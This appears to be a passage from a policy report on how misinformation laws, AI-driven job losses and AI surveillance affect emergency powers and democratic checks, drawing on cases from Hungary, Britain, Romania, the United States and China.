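Scaremongering was already a crime in Hungary before Covid-19, but only "at the site of a public emergency". Csaba Győry, in Verfassungsblog's *Fighting Fake News or Fighting Inconvenient Truths?* (2020), doubts that this wording could cover a nationwide epidemic, so parliament had some reason to change the law. From March 31, 2020, publicly spreading a falsehood or distorted fact during a "special legal order" was punishable by up to five years in prison if it could obstruct the country's defence against the danger.

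Győry objects that nobody could know in April 2020 which statements would hinder the defence against the virus, when even scientists disagreed about how to stop it. Even a true report that a hospital had run out of equipment might make patients refuse to go there. A mayor who learned of an outbreak might therefore keep quiet.

That summer the Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 15/2020 on scare-mongering* (2020) upheld the clause but narrowed it to exclude opinions and disputed claims that only later prove false. The court's summary is unclear about what the speaker must know. It refers in one place to "knowingly false" facts and in another to facts that the speaker should have known were false, which would be easier to prove.

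*On the Constitutionality of the Punishment of Scaremongering* argues that the new wording and the court's rulings prevent prosecutors from using the clause to stifle criticism. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* says officials quickly used the penalties to intimidate critics. Both claims can be true, because an investigation can frighten people without ending in a conviction. In May 2020, police took two men from their homes over Facebook posts, one of which called the prime minister a tyrant, and released both without charge.

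The clause has no end date of its own. In June 2020, Hungary repealed the law that had let the government rule by decree, and Chesterman lists the country among those that dropped a pandemic law, but the clause stayed in the criminal code. The clause applies during any special legal order, so the emergency the government declared in 2022 over the war in Ukraine kept it in force after the pandemic.

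### Britain after the Southport killings

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police did not name him because of his age. Within hours, X users gave him an invented Muslim-sounding name and called him an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He was born in Cardiff to parents from Rwanda. The next evening a crowd attacked police and a mosque in Southport, and riots followed in more than twenty other places.

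A judge let the press name the suspect on August 1. The worst violence came two and three days later, when crowds attacked hotels that housed asylum seekers. The false story probably helped start the riots, but correcting it did not stop them, and many rioters were angry about immigration regardless of who the killer was. AI played little part. Some accounts posted AI-generated images of menacing Muslim men, but the central lie was a line of text that didn't take AI to write.

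The state responded mostly to the violence. Police made about 1,800 arrests, and prosecutors charged more than 1,000 people, mainly with violent disorder and similar crimes. Some people went to prison for what they had written, usually for incitement. The best-known, Lucy Connolly, received a 31-month sentence under a 1986 law against stirring up racial hatred, for a post that told people to set fire to the hotels.

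Very few convictions were for spreading false information. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to send a message that one knows to be false in order to cause real harm. A court jailed a man for three months for this offence after he pretended on TikTok that rioters were chasing him. Police also arrested a woman whose post had helped spread the invented name, but released her without charge for lack of evidence. The offence predated the riots, and Parliament passed no broader law against misinformation after them. A House of Commons committee concluded in July 2025 that the act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force during the riots, because it does not restrict most misleading content that is legal.

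Facial recognition is the clearest case of wider surveillance. On August 1, 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national programme against violent disorder that included wider use of the technology. A year later the government announced ten more vans with cameras that compare passers-by with a police watchlist. It opened a consultation on a law specific to the technology only in December 2025, after use had already expanded.

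False information was not the main reason for this. Police in London and South Wales were already using the cameras, and ministers also wanted them for shoplifting and other ordinary crime. Riots also lead to such demands when no well-known false claim is involved. During the English riots of 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron considered cutting suspected rioters off from social media, then dropped the idea.

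One response aimed to tell the public more and gave the government no new power over speech. In August 2025, new police guidance encouraged forces to consider releasing the nationality and ethnicity of people charged in high-profile cases, partly to prevent another information vacuum.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled poorly, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On December 2 the Constitutional Court confirmed the result after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about the campaign, and on December 6 the court annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

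The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and influencers who were paid to promote Georgescu without saying it was advertising. They also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The judges based their decision on undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI, which they said had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. They did not find that anyone had changed votes.

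The case was mostly about who had paid for the videos and who was spreading them, and less about whether they were true. There was little public evidence of AI-made content. The evidence of foreign interference was also incomplete when the court ruled. The documents compared the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove that Russia had paid for it. Romanian journalists then reported that a campaign paid for by the governing National Liberal Party had ended up promoting Georgescu. The prosecutor general did not publicly present evidence of a broad Russian influence campaign until September 2025.

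The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. If Romania's Constitutional Court had not annulled the 2024 presidential election, a candidate who had broken campaign law might have become president, and prosecuting him later would have been a poor remedy. But the court acted on its own initiative, four days after confirming the first-round result, on evidence that the executive had chosen to release.

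The annulment briefly strengthened the people already in office, since Iohannis stayed on after his term ended in December until he resigned in February 2025. Officials barred Georgescu from the new election, and a government ordinance required platforms to remove unlawful election material within five hours of an order from the election authorities. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the new vote in May. The losing candidate, George Simion, asked the court to annul that result too, citing foreign interference, but it refused. This single refusal is weak evidence that the precedent has not made annulment routine.

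### Rules for AI-made content

Newer laws aimed at AI are mostly narrower. A European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Officials enforcing it have to check whether the person pictured consented, but they don't have to judge whether a political claim is true.

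The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Digital rights groups support the aim but object that the deadline gives platforms a strong reason to delete content before checking whether the complaint is valid. Before signing the law, President Trump said he would use it for himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

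Labelling rules allow content to stay up but require disclosure of how it was made. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-made output so that software can detect it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. China has similar rules but also requires internet users to register under their real names, which is much more useful for surveillance than labelling AI content. South Korea's constitutional court struck down a real-name rule, and German law forbids services to demand real names when they don't need them.

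Labels may not work well either. Chesterman considers synthetic text nearly impossible to label consistently and expects the same to become true of images and video. Marking authentic material from trusted organizations may be easier, but many users will not bother to check for the marks.

The United States shows that a government may do little even when AI-made political content is widespread. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others made opponents appear to say things they had not said. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's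 *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

US federal agencies mostly relied on existing law. In January 2024, robocalls using a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered cloned voices. That September, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule for AI, saying its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already applied regardless of the technology used. More than twenty states passed laws on political deepfakes, but in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one for violating free speech.

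Courts and free speech law did restrain governments, which fits the view that institutions can absorb disruption. But self-interest may explain federal inaction just as well, since about 90 percent of the AI-generated ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who controlled Congress and the presidency.

### Ordinary lawmaking or tools of censorship

Supporters of targeted rules can point out that democracies have long punished some false or harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation. A ban on fake nude images protects people from a specific harm, and a legislature can debate and amend it like any other law. Supporters can also argue that if governments do nothing, unelected private companies will decide what billions of people see, and people will have no way to appeal those decisions.

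Critics mainly worry that once platforms have a system for removing nude images within 48 hours, a government can ask them to use it on other material. Lim and Bradshaw add that laws in countries with strong courts give less liberal governments an excuse to pass their own, as Kyrgyzstan's borrowing suggests. CPJ reports that in July 2025 Kyrgyzstan went on to introduce penalties for "false or unreliable" information in the media and online. But Chesterman's dates weaken this argument somewhat, because less free countries were passing such laws well before most Western countries did. Western laws gave those governments a better excuse, but probably not much new power.

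In 2023 the Indian government gave itself the power to have an official unit label online reports about its own business as false, but the Bombay High Court struck this down in 2024. In February 2026 the government amended the same set of rules to require labels on AI-generated content and cut the deadline for platforms to obey removal orders to three hours. Two months later it circulated draft amendments to expand its oversight of digital media, which raised concerns about censorship, according to International IDEA (2026).

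## What job losses do to politics and state power

Job losses would lead to centralized control only if unemployment changed how people vote, those votes elected leaders who want fewer checks on their power, and those leaders then removed the checks. Economists have studied the effect on votes closely, but there is much less evidence on the later steps.

### Financial crises and far-right votes

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 banking crises. From 1919 on, far-right parties averaged about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after it, while the far left made no comparable gain. After adjustment for economic growth and inflation, the far right's rise was about 30 percent, which would take a party from 10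 percent of the vote to 13.

Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. Banking crises usually bring deeper recessions, so the researchers also looked at severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output fell by an average of 5.8 percent a year. These did not produce the same shift either. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a shorter article by the same researchers, suggests that voters may excuse a recession caused by an oil shock but not one they blame on reckless bankers and the politicians who bailed them out.

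If that explanation is right, the reaction to AI-driven job losses would depend partly on whom people blamed. AI companies are easy to identify, and voters who thought the government had favoured these companies might react as voters did to the bank bailouts.

Banking crises also made countries harder to govern. Government majorities shrank, anti-government demonstrations almost tripled and riots doubled. Most of the political effects disappeared within ten years. A divided parliament may refuse a leader new powers, but it may also be unable to pass laws, which gives the leader a reason to rule by decree.

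The study has some weaknesses. Whatever weakened the banks may also have angered voters. The estimate for the years between the world wars is not statistically significant, and Germany and Italy account for part of it. The parties the study counts as far-right vary widely. They include Norway's Progress Party, which rose from 3.7 percent of the vote in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989, after a banking crisis. The party was in government from 2013 to 2020, and Norway's courts and parliament remained as strong as before.

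Other populist leaders have done more damage. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), by the same three economists, studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900 and found that checks on the executive typically weakened under them. A crisis is therefore much more dangerous if it puts such a leader in charge than if it raises a party's vote by a few points.

### Why the Depression ended democracy in only some countries

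De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2012), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars. They found that far-right parties gained votes when the economy had done badly for three years or more, but that a single bad year had no reliable effect.

The effect was fairly small on average. Germany's economy grew by about 18 percent in the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16 percent in the three years to 1932. According to the study's basic estimate, a reversal of that size would add 4.7 percentage points to the far-right vote. The German far right actually gained about 40 points, or 19 if one counts two conservative nationalist parties as far right throughout.

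A slump like Germany's added an estimated 7.8 points to the far-right vote in countries that had not been democracies before 1914, but only about one-seventh as much in older democracies. Even excluding Germany, the far-right vote rose by more than 8 points after 1929 in countries defeated in the First World War, compared with 2.5 points elsewhere. Communist parties did not benefit from the slump in the same way, partly because they treated social democrats as their main enemy while fascists promised to intervene in the economy.

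The researchers measured votes, which are a poor guide to which democracies survived. The table adds whether each democracy survived to the vote shares from their study.

| Country | Far-right vote before the Depression | Highest far-right vote afterwards | What happened to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6% (1928) | 43.2% (1932) | Hitler ended it in 1933 |
| Romania | 1.2% (1928) | 25.1% (1937) | The king ended it in 1938 |
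| Belgium | 0% (1929) | 18.6% (1936) | It survived until the German invasion of 1940 |
| Austria | 0% (1923) | 9.2% (1930) | The chancellor ended it in 1933 |
| Britain | 0% (1929) | 0% (1935) | It survived |

Belgium's far right won twice the vote share of Austria's, but only Belgian democracy survived. When the leader of Belgium's fascist Rexist party ran in a Brussels by-election in 1937, the other parties united behind the prime minister, who won easily. In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss stopped parliament from meeting in March 1933 and ruled under a 1917 economic emergency law. The law was still in force fifteen years after the First World War, and it helped him end Austrian democracy.

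Germany was already under a form of emergency rule before Hitler took office. From 1930, chancellors lacked a reliable majority in parliament, and President Hindenburg let them govern by emergency decree. By 1932 he was issuing far more decrees than parliament was passing laws, and parliament had lost most of its influence.

Governments also used coercion to defend themselves against extremists. Finland passed a law in January 1930 that let it dissolve associations promoting illegal activity. It used the law against communist groups and barred communists from parliament that November. Finnish democracy survived, but communists had fewer rights.

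About a quarter of workers in the United States were unemployed in 1933. The federal government grew greatly, but elections continued and courts could still strike down its programmes. The severity of a slump is therefore a poor predictor of whether democracy will survive it. The choices of people already in power mattered at least as much as the votes of the unemployed. In Austria and Romania, leaders already in office ended democracy before the far right could win an election.

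Technological job losses have also led to repression. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, recall the riots against machines during Britain's Industrial Revolution. In 1812, after textile workers known as Luddites had smashed machines in several counties, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent in thousands of soldiers. The death penalty lapsed in 1814, but Parliament restored it in 1817. The government was responding to sabotage more than to unemployment, which supports the idea that job losses produce harsh measures mainly when they lead to violence.

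### Robots, Chinese imports and votes

Studies of automation and trade are closer to the case of AI than studies of banking crises, but simple comparisons between towns can be misleading. Towns that lose factories also differ from other towns in their residents' age, education and much else, and those differences could produce effects that seem to come from lost jobs.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, dealt with this by estimating each voter's exposure to robots in three steps:

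1. They estimated which occupations a person like this would probably have had before automation.
2. They scored how easily machines could do each of those occupations.
3. They combined the result with how fast the person's country was adopting robots that year.

Measuring exposure by the jobs people would once have had matters because someone a robot has already replaced may now work in a shop, where their exposure would look low. An earlier version of the study, by Anelli and the same co-authors, also predicted each country's robot use from the pace of adoption in other countries, which local politics is unlikely to have influenced.

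In 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people with more exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and the effects of globalization. In the earlier version, exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

The main weakness is that exposure is an estimate of risk, not a record of who lost a job. The finding also doesn't explain why voters turned right rather than left. Stanig told PsyPost he suspected that the decline of labour unions was part of the reason. Office workers replaced by AI may react differently from factory workers, especially if they have never relied on a union.

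Frey and his co-authors compared local labour markets in the 2016 US presidential election and found that Donald Trump did significantly better where robots had spread more, even after allowing for trade and offshoring. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

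Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes in a hundred could have decided the result. The study also compares places, so it cannot show whether the people who lost work to robots changed their votes. Their neighbours may have changed theirs instead because the town was declining.

For *The economic origins of authoritarian values*, Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues (2021) surveyed people across Britain and compared regions by how much Chinese imports had hurt local employers. People in the harder-hit regions held more authoritarian values, which put conformity and obedience ahead of personal freedom. *Local economic shocks from globalisation*, also by Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues, connects these values to the 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

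A single survey cannot rule out that people with more liberal values had moved away from declining regions. Preferring obedience is also different from wanting weaker courts or fewer elections. But in the surveys after September 11, Huddy and colleagues found that people with authoritarian attitudes wanted more surveillance. If job losses make such attitudes more common, a later wave of AI-enabled crime could increase demand for surveillance more than it otherwise would.

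The studies of robots and imports all compare people or places that suffered more with others that suffered less, so they cannot show how a whole country would vote if AI eliminated jobs almost everywhere at once.

### Benefits and the power to withhold them

Others predict that governments will respond to AI-driven job losses mainly with benefits, retraining and taxes. The best recent test is the spring of 2020, when the Covid-19 lockdowns pushed US unemployment to almost 15 percent, the highest since the Depression. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, later cut the supplement to $300, and let it end in September 2021. It also expanded the child tax credit, but the expansion ended that December. The federal government spent enormous sums, but neither measure outlasted the shock.

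But people expected most of those jobs to come back. If AI eliminated jobs permanently, voters would have more reason to demand that the payments continue, and governments would probably keep more of them.

The response to Chinese imports was much weaker. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that benefit payments rose in the American regions that lost most from this competition, but mainly through general programmes such as disability and health insurance. The programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade was small, and in 2022 Congress let it lapse for new applicants. A government may do little when job losses are gradual and local.

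Automation may at least leave governments more money for benefits than import competition did. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas companies that adopt robots are usually successful. Colantone told Bocconi University that these companies therefore produce resources that a government could redistribute.

A welfare state can grow without weakening checks on the executive, and it can add new ones. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. Sweden and Denmark have some of the world's largest welfare states and some of its strongest democracies.

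The best objection is that people who depend on the state for their income are easier to control, and there is good evidence that this can happen. *Conditionality and Coercion* (2019), by the political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young, describes how mayors in rural Hungary used their control over places in a public works programme for the unemployed to put pressure on voters. They could threaten to deny work to people who supported the opposition.

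In Alaska, a governor cut payments to residents on his own, but voters punished him for it. Since 1982 the state has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment, reducing the incomes of hundreds of thousands of people, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. Walker's popularity fell, he abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner of that election had promised larger dividends.

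The two cases differ mostly in how much discretion officials had. A Hungarian mayor could single out individuals, while Alaska's governor had to cut everyone's payment at once and in public. A basic income that the law guarantees to everyone would therefore give officials much less power over individuals than a jobs programme whose managers choose the participants.

Benefits can also bring more surveillance, because officials need to know who qualifies. The Netherlands built a system called SyRI that combined government records on people's work, taxes, debts and benefits to find possible fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped it for violating the right to privacy. A government may expand welfare and surveillance through the same programme, so a prediction that treats them as alternatives is too simple.

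*Gradual Disempowerment* goes further than the Hungarian case, arguing that governments could stop responding to citizens whose labour and taxes they no longer need. Oil states are the nearest comparison, but researchers disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that it did. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect in general. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. If oil is a fair guide, a country that already has strong institutions could probably keep them while living on AI revenue. The comparison is imperfect, though, because even oil states still need many workers.

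### AI and American jobs in late 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The number of jobs was nearly unchanged, falling by 6,000.

The low unemployment rate is less reassuring because some of the fall came from people leaving the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But there is little sign that AI had driven these people to give up. The number who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them fell by 120,000 in November, to 328,000. The economy also needs fewer new jobs when immigration is low, according to the economist Dean Baker, who said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds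 jobs in November* (2026) that the recent average of 47,000 a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

Figures on announced layoffs show more of AI's influence. Companies blamed AI for 142,393 planned job cuts from January to November, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). This was about a fifth of all announced cuts. If all those workers had lost their jobs and were still unemployed, they would make up about 2 percent of the country's 6.9 million unemployed. Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent over the same period (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

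These figures could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, and *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) questions whether labour market data support employers' explanations. But a company that uses AI to avoid hiring announces no cuts. Reduced hiring would affect young people first. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study that estimated a 19 percent shortfall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

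AI is also creating some jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. The new jobs don't offset the losses for the people laid off, since few graphic designers become electricians, and the construction work is temporary. So far, job losses are mostly limited to fields such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

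The losses could still arrive suddenly. Goldman's economists estimate that AI could displace one in eleven workers, and they find that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If all those workers lost their jobs at once and none found another, unemployment would rise from 4 percent to about 13 percent. That is an extreme case, but even a third of that increase would be a serious shock. At first, it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary recession, and ordinary recessions have done little to help extremist parties. The danger would be greater later if the economy recovered but the jobs did not return, because evidence from the Depression suggests that people turn to extremists after several bad years.

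So far, fear of AI-driven job losses has entered American politics through elections. Before the November 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was probably not the main reason, since Americans had faced about five years of high inflation. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

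Experts expect proposals from the new Congress that fit the prediction of a larger welfare state. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Xinhua that Democrats would probably propose job incentives and expand education and training. These measures would cost money but would not give the president new powers over people. The election also increased the checks on President Trump, because from January 2027 his opponents will control the committees that investigate the executive branch, and he would need their votes to pass any new emergency law.

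## Whether AI makes emergency powers harder to give back

A legislature can refuse a president new emergency powers and still leave in place the surveillance funded under earlier ones. In the past, large-scale surveillance was limited by the number of people it required. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 residents, as well as some 180,000 informants. That was expensive, and any of those people could leak information, quit or disobey.

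### From listeners to software

AI can reduce the work at most stages of surveillance:

1. Collecting: cameras, phones and payment systems record much of what people do, whether or not anyone is interested.
2. Identifying: software attaches a name to a face or a licence plate.
3. Reading: software transcribes calls and translates or summarizes messages.
4. Choosing: a model scores people and passes the highest scores to an officer.
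5. Acting: officers still have to question, search or arrest someone.

Suppose a government wants to monitor a million people, each of whom produces six minutes of recorded calls a day. Listening to all 100,000 hours would take 12,500 officers working eight hours a day. If software transcribes everything and picks out one person in a thousand, 13 officers can listen to the calls of those 1,000 people. But if only ten of the million were planning an attack, at least 990 of the 1,000 would be innocent.

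A government may drop an expensive measure even if no law forces it to, so cost affects which measures last. The US Office of Censorship had more than 14,000 employees at its peak in the Second World War and closed within months of Japan's surrender. The secret copying of telegrams, which needed far fewer people, went on for thirty years. But Higgs's theory suggests that a programme with few employees also has fewer people to defend it, though the companies that supply the software could defend it instead.

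Some legal protections also depended on surveillance being expensive. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a tracking device that police had used on a suspect's car for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for that long would have taken a large team of agents.

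Deleting the data may not be enough to give back an emergency power, because a model trained on the data can remain. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete both customers' pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from them. A sunset clause for AI surveillance would need to cover both the data and the models.

Time limits could also become less useful if technology changed much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, in a contested forecast, that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade while human institutions kept to their old schedules. At that rate, an emergency power with a three-year sunset clause would last through what used to be thirty years of technical change before legislators had to reconsider it.

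### Staff who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways soldiers, police and intelligence officers restrain a government. If the government harms the people they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organizations. Automating their work would weaken both restraints, and a state that could predict unrest might stop protests before they put any pressure on it. This is an argument about what AI could do, and the paper has no data on how often officers refuse orders.

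Events in East Germany in 1989 give the argument some support. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the forces waiting there did not shoot. A month later Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to the crowd on his own initiative.

Staff seem to be a weaker check on quiet surveillance than on violence. American officials collected telegrams for decades without a staff revolt. Staff have checked surveillance mainly by leaking, as Snowden did with the phone records programme, and a team of 13 has fewer potential leakers than one of 12,500.

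A person can also keep the formal right to refuse without having time to use it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including Lavender, which the Israeli military used to recommend people in Gaza as targets. The military says analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports say they spent about 20 seconds on each, checking only that the target was male, although the system misidentified people about 10 percent of the time.

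AI does not always replace staff, however. The Chinese region of Xinjiang monitors Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with a system called IJOP, which combines biometric, medical, location and other data. The region also advertised about 90,000 security jobs in the year to July 2017, by researcher Adrian Zenz's count. Sania and colleagues report that IJOP used simple rules, rather than machine learning, to decide whom to detain. Mass repression there required many willing officers but did not require very advanced AI.

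### Police purchases and unrest in China

The best data on whether unrest leads governments to buy AI surveillance, and whether it works, come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines reports of 9,267 local events from 2014 to 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. About a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as boycott threats. The researchers found 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

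Their basic model follows each prefecture, a unit below the province, over time:

police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The controls include local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter (roughly 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7). Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters.

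Something else, such as rapid local growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one prefecture may keep people there at home. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measures and the presence of unrest elsewhere that day. The researchers then looked only at the variation in unrest that these predictors explained. Estimated this way, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone did not predict purchases, so storms probably did not affect police spending directly.

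Testing whether the technology reduced unrest was harder, because police bought more of it where they had more trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in places where police already had more AI:

unrest = b × favourable weather + c × (favourable weather × past AI purchases) + other terms

In the main estimate, b was about 0.92 and c about −0.23, so a one-standard-deviation increase in past AI purchases reduced the effect of favourable weather by a quarter, to 0.69. A similar increase in combined purchases of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies.

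This is good but not conclusive evidence that the technology suppressed unrest. Police had no control over the weather, but they chose how much AI to buy, and those who bought more may also have done other things to prevent protests. Two of the four versions of the estimate also just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That fits the claim that AI makes a government less dependent on officers on the street.

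The companies gained too. In the two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. These police suppliers also produced more than companies that had won contracts from schools, hospitals and similar bodies in equally troubled places, although the difference is no longer statistically significant in one version of the analysis that adjusts for company and contract size. The police suppliers were also about three times as likely to start exporting.

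Police purchases returned to normal after unrest, but the equipment presumably stayed, so each episode could add to what police already had. This ratchet effect would require no new law, and the companies would also have a reason to oppose cuts. The study does not show whether police ever gave up the technology, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

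### Why democracies may differ

Chinese police can buy facial recognition systems without being challenged by an independent court or an opposition party, and preventing unrest is one of the government's main goals. In a democracy, most protests are legal, and a police chief who used facial recognition to stop them could end up in court.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it from China in years of unrest, and their institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Mature democracies showed neither pattern.

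Mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals for surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for other countries, probably because they are richer. The data leave out purchases from domestic companies, so an American city that responded to riots by buying American cameras would not appear in them.

Fear of facial recognition does not always stop people from protesting. In March 2025, Hungary, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. In June, more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them. Even with the technology, punishing a crowd of that size required political will.

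### Cameras, vans and phones

Flock Safety, a private American company, sells cameras that read licence plates. Sania and colleagues report that the cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities and connect to state and national databases, including one run by the FBI. The customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, and each owns the data it collects. Informal data sharing between customers has let federal agencies get around state laws.

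Police have to record a reason for each search of Flock's data, but many give vague reasons, so the records are hard to audit. The digital rights group EFF examined about 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches related to protests. So American police have also used AI surveillance around protests, although the searches do not show that it discouraged anyone from attending.

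Police in the United States normally don't need a warrant to note a licence plate on a public road. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A dense network of cameras could reveal almost as much, but lower courts have mostly declined to apply the ruling to plate readers.

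US immigration agents also carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people by scanning their faces. Illinois sued over it in January 2026 and alleged that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. Congress had passed no law specifically about facial recognition when agents began using the app in 2025.

In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Sania and colleagues still describe the rules as a patchwork of recommendations. In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of vans from ten to fifty.

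The European Union has stricter rules. Its AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases, when police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. The act does not cover national security, so a government could avoid these limits by giving the work to its intelligence service.

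Few of these programmes began as emergency powers. Sania and colleagues say that a security crisis preceded three of their six systems (IJOP, Lavender and Flock). But Flock's founder started the company after a series of property crimes in his Atlanta neighbourhood, not a national emergency. Moscow's Sfera system began as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

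Officials have formally shut down only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, which was Amsterdam's attempt to detect welfare fraud. Tests found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch, and the city concluded that it performed worse than the existing method. Amsterdam could stop partly because it had tested the system before depending on it. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, but nobody has confirmed this. The other four are expanding.

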